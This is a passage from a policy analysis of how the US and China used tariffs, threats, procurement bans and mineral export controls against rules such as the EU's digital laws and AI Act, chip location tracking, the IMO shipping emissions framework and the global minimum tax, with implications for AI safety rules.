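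A Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, answered the December threat by saying that the rules "apply equally and fairly to all companies operating in the EU", according to LexisNexis. Both statements can be true. The thresholds do not mention nationality, and any law about very large platforms will fall mostly on the country where they are based. But legislators also knew which companies the thresholds would cover, so the neutral wording does not rule out a protectionist motive. ITIF's complaint about the lack of a defence is stronger, because the EU could add one without letting large companies escape the law. ITIF contrasts the DMA with Britain's version, which sets rules company by company and lets firms justify their conduct. An AI safety rule could avoid part of this complaint by letting developers prove that a large model is safe.

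ITIF also worries that similar laws are spreading. Japan and Britain have adopted them, and Brazil and South Korea are considering them. Washington might therefore benefit from punishing the EU even if the EU never changed its law, because other governments would see that they might be punished for copying it.

### What the EU enforced and what it softened

American pressure has had little visible effect on the DMA and the DSA themselves. The Commission continued to fine companies after each threat, and Washington repeated its demand in October 2026, which suggests it had not got what it wanted. The EU did agree to talks, and in April 2026 US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said the two sides were discussing the DMA "really for the first time ever".

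The Commission has shown signs of caution in using its powers. In September 2025 Šefčovič reportedly held up the Google fine because of the tariff negotiations, though only for a few days. The fines are also far below the legal maximum of 10% of worldwide revenue. Alphabet, Google's parent, had revenue of $403 billion, according to Superville and Binkley. The Commission fined it about $1 billion, or 0.25% of its revenue, when the maximum would have been about $40 billion. The low fines could reflect fear of retaliation, but the Commission also has to fit each fine to the gravity and length of the breach, and it rarely comes near the maximum in competition cases either.

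The threats may even have encouraged the EU to restrict its own market. It has been preparing a "tech sovereignty" package that would extend "Buy European" preferences to technology. According to Steptoe's *The EU's Upcoming Tech Sovereignty Regulations Could Further Disrupt US-EU Trade Negotiations*, the EU wants to depend less on American hardware and software because of growing distrust between Europe and the US.

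### Why the EU delayed parts of the AI Act

The AI Act changed more than the two platform laws did. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed a "digital omnibus", a package to simplify several laws, and in 2026 the European Parliament and member states agreed on revised dates for the Act.

| Part of the EU's AI rules | Original date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | August 2026 | Delayed to December 2027 |
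| Duties for high-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2027 | Delayed to August 2028 |
| Duties for general-purpose models, including those with systemic risk | August 2025 | Not delayed |
| Commission's power to enforce the duties on general-purpose models | August 2026 | Not delayed |
| AI Liability Directive, a separate proposal to help people sue for harm | None set | Abandoned in 2025 |

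The practical reason for the delay was that the technical standards were not ready. A company can show that a high-risk system complies with the law by following European standards, but the bodies writing them missed their 2025 deadline. Without the standards, each manufacturer would have had to work out for itself what the law meant by terms such as adequate accuracy or human oversight. The EU would have had some reason to delay these duties even without lobbying.

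In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in the EU's AI rules for both high-risk systems and general-purpose models. Sweden's prime minister had already called for a pause. The Commission initially ruled one out, but four months later it proposed a pause for high-risk systems.

The United States also applied pressure throughout. Vice-President JD Vance attacked European AI regulation in Paris in February 2025, the same week the Commission announced it would drop the liability directive. That timing proves little, because the Commission had been drafting its annual work programme for weeks. A Financial Times report that November is better evidence, because in it a senior EU official said the EU had been "engaging" with the Trump administration on changes to the AI Act. Lutnick and Greer met Henna Virkkunen, the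 commissioner responsible for digital policy, a few days after she presented the package, and Eunews (2025) described the package as already winking at American multinationals.

The EU's choice of which rules to delay suggests that US pressure was not the main cause. American developers had most to gain from a delay to the duties on general-purpose models, but those duties stayed on schedule. The EU delayed the rules for high-risk systems, which many European manufacturers, banks and hospitals make or use, and for which the standards were missing. The EU also got nothing in return. Five days after the Commission published its proposal, Lutnick was still demanding changes to digital rules before he would lower the steel tariffs.

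Unfinished standards and European industry therefore explain most of the delay. American pressure probably made the delay easier for officials to accept and may have sped up the decision. The rules on the most capable models survived, which matters for AI safety, but regulators have been able to enforce them only since August 2026 and have not yet imposed a large fine on an American developer under them.

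### China's objection to trackable chips

The EU dispute began with laws already in force, but China acted against location verification for chips when US officials and legislators had only proposed it. This feature would let an exporter verify roughly where a chip is and notice if someone had smuggled it to a forbidden country.

One method checks a chip's location by timing its replies. A server in Singapore sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, so a reply from Beijing, about 4,500 km away, would take at least 45 milliseconds. If the reply arrives in 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within about 1,000 km of Singapore. A smuggler can delay a reply, which makes the chip seem farther away, but cannot speed it up. The method fails if someone extracts the key and uses it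 elsewhere.

In May 2025 Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks on export-controlled chips. On 23 July the White House's AI Action Plan recommended exploring them. Eight days later China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors (hidden means of access) in the H20, a slower chip that Nvidia had designed for China. The regulator cited American legislators' calls for tracking and claims by American experts that Nvidia already had mature technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely. It offered no technical evidence that the H20 contained either feature. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors or "kill switches" and argued that building them in would give hackers a way to attack.

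The suspicion had some basis. That August, Reuters reported that US authorities had hidden tracking devices in some shipments of AI servers they thought might end up in China. The devices were in the packaging and the servers rather than in the chips.

China discouraged purchases of the H20 without banning it outright. In August officials urged companies to avoid the chip, especially for government work, according to Bloomberg. In September they told large technology companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip made for China, the Financial Times reported. Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s in its quarter to April 2025, before Washington began requiring a licence for them. In the quarter to October, when exports were possible again, it sold about $50 million worth. The company blamed "geopolitical issues and the increasingly competitive market in China".

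Concern about tracking was only one of China's possible motives. Lutnick had said on television in July that the United States was selling China only Nvidia's fourth-best chip, and the Financial Times reported that senior Chinese officials found this insulting. Beijing also wanted its technology companies to buy from Huawei and other domestic chipmakers. Reuters reported that in January 2026, after Washington allowed exports of the much more powerful H200, China approved some purchases of it. If fear of backdoors had been decisive, China would have had little reason to approve a better chip from the same company.

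Chinese pressure did not make American legislators drop the idea of compulsory location controls. Nvidia developed location software, which it described in December 2025, but made it optional for customers. Chinese pressure may have influenced that choice, though Nvidia already opposed compulsory controls and had customers in other countries who might dislike them.

The dispute is a warning for compute governance, because many proposals rely on chips that can report their location or how their owners use them. China's regulator treated location checks and remote shutdown as parts of the same threat. A coalition that wanted only location checks would have to convince buyers that the chips could not be shut down remotely, for example by letting them inspect the software that controls the chips. Buyers would still have to trust that the chips were running the software they had inspected.

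The coalition could accept losing chip sales in China if it wanted to keep foreign chips out of the country, since a Chinese boycott would also keep them out. A boycott would be a serious problem if the coalition wanted to monitor chips inside China, because untracked domestic chips would replace the tracked foreign ones. Location checks are therefore most useful in countries that want foreign chips badly enough to accept the checks, such as those that smugglers route chips through.

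### When a government punishes a company's own limits

Anthropic wanted assurances from the Pentagon that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. No safety law required the company to seek these assurances. The Pentagon insisted on the right to use the models for any lawful purpose. On 27 February 2026, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk.

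The designation bars defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon. Congress wrote these powers mainly to keep sabotage and spying out of government systems, and they are usually aimed at suppliers influenced by foreign adversaries. Anthropic told the courts that it could lose billions of dollars in revenue, partly because the label might lead other customers to avoid it.

The government argued that a supplier able to alter or restrict a model could interfere with a military operation it disapproved of. Anthropic replied that it could not change or switch off a model already running on the military's classified systems. Nvidia had given much the same answer to Chinese officials, who feared it could control its chips after selling them.

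The department had issued its designations under two different laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one, accepting that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web. The September ruling still stood in mid-November, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer noted in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

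The appeals court's reasoning could apply well beyond Anthropic. Safety rules often require a developer to keep some control over its models, so that it can withdraw one that proves dangerous or block a harmful use. If that control counts as a security risk, a developer could lose government business by obeying such a rule. Obeying a foreign rule would look worse, because officials could argue that another government might order the developer to restrict a model during a crisis. This is an inference, since the court did not rule on safety legislation.

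The case also shows that a limit achieves little when only one supplier insists on it. Within hours of Hegseth's announcement, OpenAI said it had agreed to supply models for the Pentagon's classified work. The company said its contract ruled out similar uses, but it accepted the "all lawful purposes" wording that Anthropic had rejected. The Pentagon did not need Anthropic to give in, because it could buy elsewhere. If all the leading developers had insisted on the same contract terms, the military would have found it much harder to exclude them, but the developers might have faced an antitrust case for agreeing on terms.

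A government has unusual power over a company based in its own country, so the case is a poor guide to what Washington could do to a European developer. But procurement bans also work across borders, and a foreign company would have fewer constitutional protections in American courts.

### What the threats caused

The link between a limit and a punishment is clearest in the Anthropic case, because the dispute over the company's conditions led directly to the designation, which one court ruled was retaliation. But the punishment did not change the limit. Eight months later, Anthropic was still fighting in court and the Pentagon had changed suppliers.

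The summons over the H20 cited the tracking proposals, but the boycott had too many other possible causes to count as a clear case of retaliation against them. China later approved some H200 purchases, but the United States had not promised to give up location checks, so the approval cannot have been a reward for such a promise.

The US government openly linked its tariffs to Europe's digital rules but failed to change the two laws it complained about most. The only substantial retreat is the delay to the AI Act, which had mainly European causes.

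All of these limits already had committed defenders when the threats came. Threats may have more effect on rules that governments have not yet written, where a retreat is hard to see. South Korea, for example, promised in its recent trade deal with the United States that American companies would not face discrimination in digital services policy, according to ITIF (2026). Korean legislators have continued to discuss rules for online platforms, but any bill they pass now has to keep that promise as well as satisfy their own voters.

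## What did US threats do to global agreements on shipping emissions and corporate tax?

The EU's digital laws were already in force when Washington threatened tariffs over them, and they largely survived. In 2025 the United States also put pressure on two agreements meant to apply almost worldwide. One was a charge on ships' greenhouse-gas emissions, which still needed a final vote by governments, and they postponed the vote. The other was a minimum tax on large companies, which dozens of countries had already written into law. They kept the tax but exempted American companies from much of it.

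### The Net-Zero Framework

The Net-Zero Framework is a plan by the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, to bring the industry's emissions to net zero by about 2050. It would apply to ocean-going ships of more than 5,000 gross tonnes, which produce 85% of international shipping's carbon dioxide, according to IMO (2025). Each year a ship would have to meet two limits on its greenhouse gas emissions per unit of energy used, one stricter than the other. Dialogue Earth's *How countries failed to steer shipping to net zero* explains that a ship would initially pay $100 for every tonne of emissions between the two limits and $380 for every tonne above the looser one. A ship that was 1,000 tonnes over the stricter limit, with 400 of those tonnes also over the looser one, would owe 600 × $100 + 400 × $380 = $212,000. Ships that beat the stricter limit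 would earn credits they could sell. The payments would go into a fund that rewards clean ships and helps poorer countries.

### How a majority for the charge disappeared

In April 2025, 63 countries approved the framework in principle, 16 opposed it and 24 abstained. The American delegation left before the vote. Washington then warned of "reciprocal measures" to offset any fees charged to US ships, according to ESG Today's *International Agreement to Decarbonize Shipping Delayed After Threats from U.S.*

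The threats became more specific as the final vote approached. On 12 August four cabinet secretaries told IMO members that the United States would "not hesitate to retaliate" if they adopted the framework (US Department of Energy, *Joint Statement on Protecting American Consumers and Shipping Industries*, 2025). On 10 October three secretaries listed measures they might take against supporters, including visa restrictions on crews, higher port fees, sanctions on officials who promoted the framework, inquiries into "anticompetitive practices" and barring some countries' ships from American ports. American officials also threatened tariffs (Mongabay, *Nations delay vote on shipping decarbonization rules after fierce US resistance*, 2025).

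American officials approached governments privately, one at a time. *Trump officials accused of bullying tactics to kill a climate measure* (Friedman, Bearak and Smialek) quotes accounts of the campaign from nine diplomats. They said an Asian ambassador was told that his country's sailors would not be able to go ashore at American ports if he voted for the framework. They also said Secretary of State Marco Rubio personally threatened several small Caribbean and Latin American countries with retaliation. *US accused of threatening EU diplomats in bid to kill shipping rules* (Mathiesen, Gavin and colleagues, 2025) reports similar accounts from European officials, including threats to the visas of negotiators' relatives.

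The diplomats spoke anonymously. The US government denied making personal threats but acknowledged derailing the deal. Energy Secretary Chris Wright said publicly that he had spoken to officials in about 20 countries and had "enlisted" Rubio and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to make more calls.

The IMO met in London from 14 to 17 October. On the last day Brazil asked for a vote on adoption, but Saudi Arabia proposed adjourning for a year, and the adjournment motion took precedence, as Seas At Risk's *A year's delay for shipping's decarbonisation* explains. The motion passed by 57 votes to 49, with 21 abstentions, and would have failed if four of the 57 had voted the other way.

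Opponents might have been able to block the framework outright, because adoption needed a two-thirds majority. Herbert Engineering's *MEPC ES2 Meeting Brief* estimated that they were close to the third they needed. Adjournment took more votes than blocking adoption, but it was easier for each government to support, because it could help stop the framework without rejecting it. Another 27 delegations could vote on adjournment but not on adoption, because their countries had not joined the part of the pollution treaty that the framework would amend.

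### Who changed position, and why

China, India, Kenya and Panama had supported the framework in April but voted for the delay. Japan and South Korea abstained. For some other former supporters there is better evidence of what they feared or wanted:

| Country | Position on the delay | What the United States could threaten | Other reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bahamas | Voted for it | Trade | Not stated |
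| Antigua and Barbuda | Abstained | Trade | Not stated |
| Philippines | Voted for it or abstained | Sailors' access to American ports | Not stated |
| Greece | Abstained | Shipments of American gas | Doubts about the pace of the transition |
| Cyprus | Abstained | Shipments of American gas | Wanted a broader consensus |

The evidence of coercion is strongest for the small islands. The BBC's *Landmark deal to cut global shipping emissions in tatters after US pressure* reports that a delegate from their group said the Trump administration had put heavy pressure on the Bahamas and on Antigua and Barbuda, which depend on American trade. The only evidence for the Philippines is a European diplomat's second-hand account of the threat to its sailors.

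Greece is a more doubtful case. It had sent written reservations to the European authorities well before the vote, according to IENE's *Top Shipping Nation Greece Shies Away From Maritime Carbon Tax*, and several large Greek shipping companies opposed the framework. Cyprus said a very narrow majority would have made the rules harder to apply, though Politis' *EU Rift at IMO as Cyprus and Greece Abstain* points out that both countries' ships carry large volumes of American liquefied natural gas. Both governments may have disliked the charge and feared punishment for supporting it.

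Some of the change came from new voters. Turnout rose from 103 countries in April to 127 in October, according to CIMAC's *Extraordinary IMO MEPC meeting fails to adopt Net Zero Framework*. Even if all 24 extra voters had joined the 16 original opponents, they would have accounted for only 40 of the 57 votes for delay. Most of the other 17 therefore probably came from countries that had supported the framework or abstained in April.

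The interests of oil exporters cannot explain why those countries changed position, because Saudi Arabia, Russia and the United Arab Emirates had the same interests in April, when they lost. Their opposition made the vote closer and gave hesitant governments a motion to support, but something else must have made those governments hesitate.

Cost is a more plausible alternative. Researchers at University College London estimated that the framework could raise the cost of transporting traded goods by around 5% in 2028 and at least 20% by 2035. Dominica's ambassador feared that this would make imports more expensive on islands that rely on them. Negotiators had not yet settled how the IMO would share out the revenue, expected to be more than $11 billion a year, and both he and Papua New Guinea's delegate wanted to know. The energy consultancy Rystad doubted that there would be enough green fuel,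 according to GTR's *Momentum on landmark IMO net-zero deal "fading" after talks postponed*. Governments had known about most of these problems when they approved the draft in April, but adopting binding rules was harder while the details were unfinished.

UCL's researchers first treated the changes of position as evidence that the American threats had worked, according to India Shipping News' *Adoption of the IMO NZF delayed*. They were more cautious about a week later in India Shipping News' *Post-mortem on IMO's Net Zero Framework discussions*, which calls American and Saudi pressure central but says the causes are hard to separate. That assessment seems right, because the margin was only eight votes, so the threats could decide the outcome by swaying a few governments, and they were the largest change between April and October.

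The US threats did not work on every small country. Some Pacific island states supported the framework in October despite American pressure, having abstained in April because they thought it too weak. S&P Global's *IMO member states delay green bunker talks by a year* (2025) reports that they now considered it better than nothing.

### The second postponement

Support for the Net-Zero Framework partly recovered once countries no longer faced a final vote. At a meeting in spring 2026, 59 countries accepted it as the basis for further work, including five that had voted for the delay, according to *The IMO pendulum swings back towards the Net Zero Framework*, a summary by UCL researchers. Only two countries moved the other way. Observers told Schuler (2026, *IMO Net-Zero Framework Holds Ground After Latest Round of Climate Talks*) that in September, 38 of the countries that spoke wanted to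 keep carbon pricing and 17 opposed it.

This recovery could mean that threats had swayed governments the year before, since speaking in favour of a text is less risky than adopting it. It could also mean, more simply, that some governments had wanted more time.

The postponed adoption vote was due on 4 December 2026, but it did not take place because the IMO gave the day to its regular environment committee, according to Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week as IMO Extends MEPC 85* (2026). Arsenio Dominguez, the IMO's secretary-general, argued that forcing a decision at the expense of unity could complicate putting the rules into practice, according to Gao's *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty* (2026).

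The threats had also returned. Laura DiBella, who chairs the US Federal Maritime Commission, said she had warned major flag states, where large numbers of ships are registered, of consequences worth "billions of dollars" if they backed the original plan, according to MarineLink's *US Threatens Shipping Sanctions Over Global Carbon Tax Proposal* (2026). Once IMO members adopt an amendment like this one, it normally takes effect 16 months later without each government ratifying it. But countries with more than half of the world's registered tonnage can overturn the decision by objecting in writing, according to The Maritime Executive's *IMO Fails to Adopt and Adjourns for One Year the Net-Zero Framework*. A few large flag states could therefore stop a rule that most members supported.

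Negotiators left London with a three-page outline but did not adopt a rule. The outline would replace the two emission limits with a single limit, which would later split in two at a date not yet agreed. Companies could also invest in clean shipping projects, possibly at a profit, instead of paying into the fund. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) traces the investment option to a group of countries including Saudi Arabia and Iraq. The rules would take effect in 2029 and ships would have to comply from 2030, two years later than planned.

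The single limit is close to a US request. In November DiBella called for one target, voluntary compliance and no IMO fund, according to Ship & Bunker's *US Says IMO Net-Zero Framework "Cannot Be Adopted, Will Never Be Enforced"* (2026). The outline still allows for a compulsory charge, which the United States still opposes. Talks on the new text are due to resume in April 2027, and The Maritime Executive's *IMO Defers Decarbonization Adoption With More Discussions Set for 2027* (2026) says adoption could follow that October.

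The World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026) reports that most countries still supported the two limits and the fund in the original design in December 2026. The United States obtained both delays by threatening port fees and sanctions, which it never had to impose.

### The minimum tax and Section 899

In 2021, more than 130 countries and territories agreed to a global minimum tax, which is meant to make multinational groups with annual revenue of at least €750 million pay at least 15% tax on their profits wherever they operate. If a group pays only 5% on $100 million of profit in one country, governments charge it a top-up tax of 10%, or $10 million.

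The country where the group earned the profit has the first right to collect that top-up. If it does not, the parent company's home country can, and if neither does, other countries where the group operates can. This last resort, called the undertaxed profits rule, meant that a government could not protect its companies by staying out of the agreement. The rule worked somewhat like the Montreal Protocol's ban on trade with non-members. American politicians particularly objected to the rule because it let foreign governments tax profits that American companies had made in the United States.

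In January 2025 President Trump declared that the agreement had no force in the United States. That May the House of Representatives passed a budget bill containing Section 899, which would have raised US taxes on investors and companies from countries whose taxes it classed as unfair. These included the undertaxed profits rule and digital services taxes. Rates would have risen by five percentage points a year. A German investor paying 15% on American dividends under a tax treaty, for example, would have paid 20% in the first year and 25% in the second.

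Congress's tax analysts expected Section 899 to raise about $116 billion over ten years, which made the threat more believable than one that would only cost money to carry out. But it worried American financial firms, because it might have led foreigners to buy fewer American assets. Both sides therefore had reason to settle quickly.

On 26 June Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent asked Congress to drop Section 899. Two days later the G7, seven large rich democracies, announced an understanding that would exempt corporate groups with US parents from the undertaxed profits rule and from the top-up taxes that other groups pay to their home countries. The G7 justified the exemption on the grounds that the United States already had its own minimum taxes. Congress removed Section 899 before passing the budget in July. In January 2026 the wider group of countries behind the tax, by then 147, approved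 the exemption as a "side-by-side" arrangement.

The link between threat and concession is much clearer in the tax case than in the shipping vote, because the United States named the rule it objected to and withdrew the threat once the others conceded.

### Did the tax survive?

The exemption's effect depends on where a company earns its profit. Suppose the group paying 5% on $100 million is American. If the low-tax country has its own top-up tax, it still collects the $10 million despite the exemption. If it doesn't, no other government can collect the money under the global rules. The United States may tax some of the profit, but at a rate somewhat below 15%. Its main rule also averages a company's income across foreign countries, so high taxes in one can offset low taxes in another. A German group in the same position would still owe the full top-up.

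The exemption also weakens low-tax countries' reason for having a top-up tax. Many adopted one because another government would otherwise have collected the money. That is no longer true for American multinationals, although a country that abolished its tax would still lose revenue from other multinationals to their home governments.

The tax agreement survived as a set of national taxes, but lost its means of reaching companies from the United States, the most powerful country outside it. That loss is serious but not total, because top-up taxes in many low-tax countries still apply to American subsidiaries. The agreement could weaken further if other governments win the same exemption. Only the United States qualified at first, but other countries with comparable rules could also qualify.

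### Why one agreement stopped and the other bent

The shipping charge was vulnerable because governments had to vote for it openly before it took effect. The United States could see who supported it, and a delay was enough to keep it from starting. A delay could not have stopped the tax, because the laws were already in force and every government would have had to repeal its own.

American officials could also threaten each IMO member with a different loss, such as shore leave for its sailors or access to ports. A small island that resisted would have been punished alone, while every country would have shared the benefit of cleaner shipping. As in the theory of cascades, each government that withdrew its support made the remaining supporters less likely to win and gave the next government less reason to risk punishment.

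The framework offered those governments no compensation for retaliation. Its fund was meant for clean fuels and climate-related costs, and would have had no money until ships began to pay. The EU might have helped, but it struggled to keep its own members united. Lloyd's List's *'Furious' officials consider legal action after Greece and Cyprus break EU unity* reports that EU officials considered legal action against the two countries for abstaining. Such a case might deter another member from breaking with the EU's position, but it would not help a Caribbean country facing American tariffs.

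It was also easier to design an exemption for the tax than for the carbon price on shipping. Tax authorities know where a group's parent company is, so they can exempt American groups and keep taxing the rest. Exempting American-registered ships would have done little for the United States, because foreign ships carry most of its trade. The EU had saved part of its aviation charge in 2012 by suspending it for intercontinental flights, but exempting every voyage to an American port would have removed a large part of world shipping from the scheme. That exemption also would not have satisfied Saudi Arabia, which wanted to avoid a carbon price on fuel everywhere.

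These are only two cases, and they differ in other ways. For example, the tax dispute was mainly among rich countries that could negotiate as a group, while the shipping campaign also pressured much poorer ones. Still, the comparison suggests that exempting a retaliator can save a rule if the retaliator mainly wants relief for its own companies. An exemption is unlikely to work on a government that wants to end the rule.

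### What an exemption would cost an AI safety rule

A government that exempts some companies from a tax still collects it from the rest. But exempting even one developer from an AI rule meant to prevent a worldwide catastrophe could defeat the rule's purpose, because a dangerous model from that developer could harm people in every country that had followed the rule.

Suppose AI developers together create a 10% risk of catastrophe, and 8 percentage points of it come from the leading developer because its models reach dangerous capabilities first. A rule that cuts each developer's risk by nine-tenths would reduce the total to about 1%. If the leader is exempt, the total falls only to 8.2% (8 + 0.2). Every other developer still has to comply, but the rule achieves only a fifth of the reduction it would have achieved if it covered everyone. These figures are invented, and the result depends on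 how much of the risk comes from the leader. If ten developers were equally dangerous, exempting one would lose only a tenth of the benefit.

Competition would make the loss larger. A tax exemption adds a few percentage points to a company's profit, but an AI developer exempt from testing requirements and delays could extend its lead over rivals that still had to comply. The rivals' governments would then have a strong reason to demand the same exemption. If both the United States and China won exemptions, the rule would restrain very little.

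Exemptions would do less damage to rules that mainly protect people in the places where a product is sold. If the EU required safety tests for AI used in European hospitals, it would lose little by exempting a developer's sales elsewhere.

A coalition could also copy the tax deal's justification and exempt a country only if its own rules are good enough. The G7 applied that standard generously and accepted American taxes with a lower rate and an averaged calculation. Averaging would be much more dangerous for AI, because nine safe models do not make up for a tenth that helps someone build a biological weapon. The coalition would have to check that the country's rules covered each of its most capable models, which would require information the country might refuse to share.

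## What happens when a state answers technology controls by cutting off supplies?

A company can usually keep working while paying a tariff or port fee, but it has to stop production if it runs out of a material or part it cannot replace. China has responded to foreign technology controls with restrictions on minerals since 2023, and in 2025 it used them to win concessions that it had not obtained through its complaint to the World Trade Organization.

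### Why some cutoffs hurt more than others

The damage depends largely on how long the buyer goes without the input. If a buyer has three months' stock and needs two years to find or build a substitute, it faces a gap of 21 months.

The supplier's share of the market determines how much production stops during the gap. Suppose the buyer gets 60% of the material from the supplier that cuts it off, and other suppliers cannot increase their deliveries. The buyer draws on its stock only for the missing 60%, so three months' stock lasts five months (3 ÷ 0.6). The gap still lasts 19 months, but the buyer can run at 40% of its normal output instead of closing. To avoid any loss, it would have needed enough stock for 14.4 months of normal use (24 × 0.6).

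Replacing supplies of the minerals China controls takes a long time. Gallium is a by-product of refining aluminium ore, and germanium comes mainly from zinc refining and coal ash, so a new producer needs a refinery owner willing to add the equipment. Rare earths, a group of 17 metals used in magnets, lasers and electronics, are chemically so alike that separating them takes hundreds of repeated steps.

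A total export ban hurts friendly countries along with the target, but licensing lets a state choose whom to cut off. When every exporter must apply for a licence and name the final user, officials can approve sales to a German carmaker, refuse them to an American weapons manufacturer and delay them to a Japanese magnet maker. The applications also show officials which foreign companies depend on which materials. Officials don't have to announce a punishment, since delaying licences has the same effect, and they can ease the pressure as soon as the other government gives way.

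### From gallium to the truce

In July 2023, three days after the Netherlands published new limits on exports of chipmaking machines, China announced that exports of gallium and germanium would need licences. Exports of both metals almost stopped in August, then partly recovered as the Commerce Ministry approved applications. In December 2024, a day after Washington tightened its chip controls again, China banned sales of both metals to the United States, along with antimony and very hard materials such as synthetic diamond. The notice also threatened to punish anyone in a third country who passed the goods on, but this did not stop everyone. Reuters found that the United States imported 3,834 tonnes of antimony oxides from Thailand and Mexico between December and April, more than in almost the whole of the previous three years, although neither country mines much antimony.

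The rare-earth licences of April 2025 did more damage. Two days after President Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, China began requiring licences to export seven rare earths, and magnets containing them, to any buyer. By May its magnet exports were about three-quarters lower than a year earlier. Ford closed a Chicago car plant for a week, and some European parts makers stopped production lines even though the EU had no part in the American tariffs. The United States then restricted sales of chip-design software to China to gain leverage. After talks in London in June, China agreed to speed up licences, and the United States lifted the software restrictions in early July.

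The next exchange began with a US rule on companies owned by blacklisted firms. American suppliers need a licence to send controlled technology to companies on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's blacklist, but a listed company could often buy through an unlisted subsidiary. From 29 September 2025, the "affiliates rule" extended the restrictions to any foreign company at least half owned by listed ones. It added their stakes together, as Baker McKenzie explains, so it would cover a company owned 30% by one listed firm and 25% by another.

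On 9 October China announced its broadest export controls yet, adding five more rare earths, some processing technology and some battery materials. For the first time, the controls also applied to goods made abroad. From December, foreign manufacturers would have needed a Chinese licence to export certain products if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of the products' value. Officials would have reviewed licence applications case by case if the intended use was in advanced chips or in AI with potential military applications. This could have given Beijing a say over chip production in Taiwan and South Korea, much as American rules give Washington a say over foreign factories that use American technology.

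Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff the next day. Three weeks later he met President Xi Jinping in South Korea, and both governments suspended their newest controls for a year. According to Squire Patton Boggs, the United States suspended the affiliates rule in exchange for China's suspension of the October measures. The deal also covered tariffs, port fees and farm goods, so no one can tell exactly how much the affiliates rule mattered to either side. But the United States gave up a technology control, at least temporarily, in a bargain over minerals.

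Egan, Fisch and colleagues warned companies in *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year* (2025) that the affiliates rule would return automatically in November 2026 unless the Commerce Department acted. The department extended the rule's suspension to 10 January 2027 (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates*, 2026). China extended its suspension of new rare earth controls to the same date while the two sides negotiated a longer trade deal (AsiaOne, *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*, 2026). It also extended the suspension of its export ban on 16 US organisations by two months (Xinhua, *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities*, 2026). Two weeks later it renewed the suspension of its gallium and germanium ban (Xinhua, *China continues suspending part of control measures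 on dual-use items export*, 2026).

| Measure | Introduced | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese licences for gallium and germanium | August 2023 | In force |
| Chinese ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the US | December 2024 | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
| Chinese ban on dual-use goods (those with civilian and military uses) for US military users | December 2024 | In force |
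| Chinese licences for seven rare earths | April 2025 | In force |
| US affiliates rule | September 2025 | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| Wider Chinese controls, including on foreign-made goods | October 2025 | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |

Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) confirms that the ban on military users continued, and Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) reports that the truce never covered the April 2025 licences. China therefore kept the licensing system that had stopped production at car plants, and mainly suspended measures that had barely begun. Renewing the truce for two months instead of a year suggests that neither government wanted to resume the fight or give up the threat of doing so.

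### Why the United States allowed H20 sales again

On 9 April 2025, days after China introduced its rare-earth licences, the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell its H20 chip in China. On 14 July Nvidia said Washington had assured it that licences would be granted. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick suggested that this was a concession in exchange for access to rare-earth magnets. But Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had told the Senate after the London talks that there would be "no quid pro quo on chips ...", according to Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future*.

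Rhodium, a research firm, sees the reversal as an implicit admission that Chinese pressure had worked. The timing supports this view, as the decision came about a month after the London deal. The Financial Times also reported in July of that year that the Commerce Department had orders to avoid tough new export controls on China so as not to upset the trade talks.

American commercial aims explain other parts of the decision. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump four days before the announcement. The company argued that a ban would hand the Chinese market to Huawei, and Lutnick said he wanted Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. In August Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15% of its revenue from the sales. In December Trump allowed sales of the stronger H200 for a 25% share. Fear of losing rare earths cannot easily explain that decision, because the truce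 was already in place.

Chinese leverage therefore probably explains much of the timing, and commercial aims made the H20 an easy concession. Officials said the H20 ban had been a bargaining chip all along, but according to Rhodium they first said so only after reversing it, when the claim made the retreat look planned.

The software restrictions are a clearer case of a trade, because Washington imposed them during the minerals dispute and withdrew them soon after the deal. Rhodium calls such controls "transactional". The United States kept its controls on chipmaking machines, which Rhodium calls "foundational" and which are meant to hold back China's chip industry. China's leverage therefore worked much better against controls that American officials were already willing to trade. A coalition that wanted its chip limits to survive would have to keep them out of trade talks, which is difficult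 when the same ministers handle both.

### Nexperia

Nexperia, a Dutch company with a Chinese owner, makes simple chips such as transistors and diodes that carmakers buy in huge numbers. It produces many of the silicon wafers for these chips in Europe, but before the dispute about 70% of its shipments came from a packaging and testing plant in Dongguan, in southern China, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute*.

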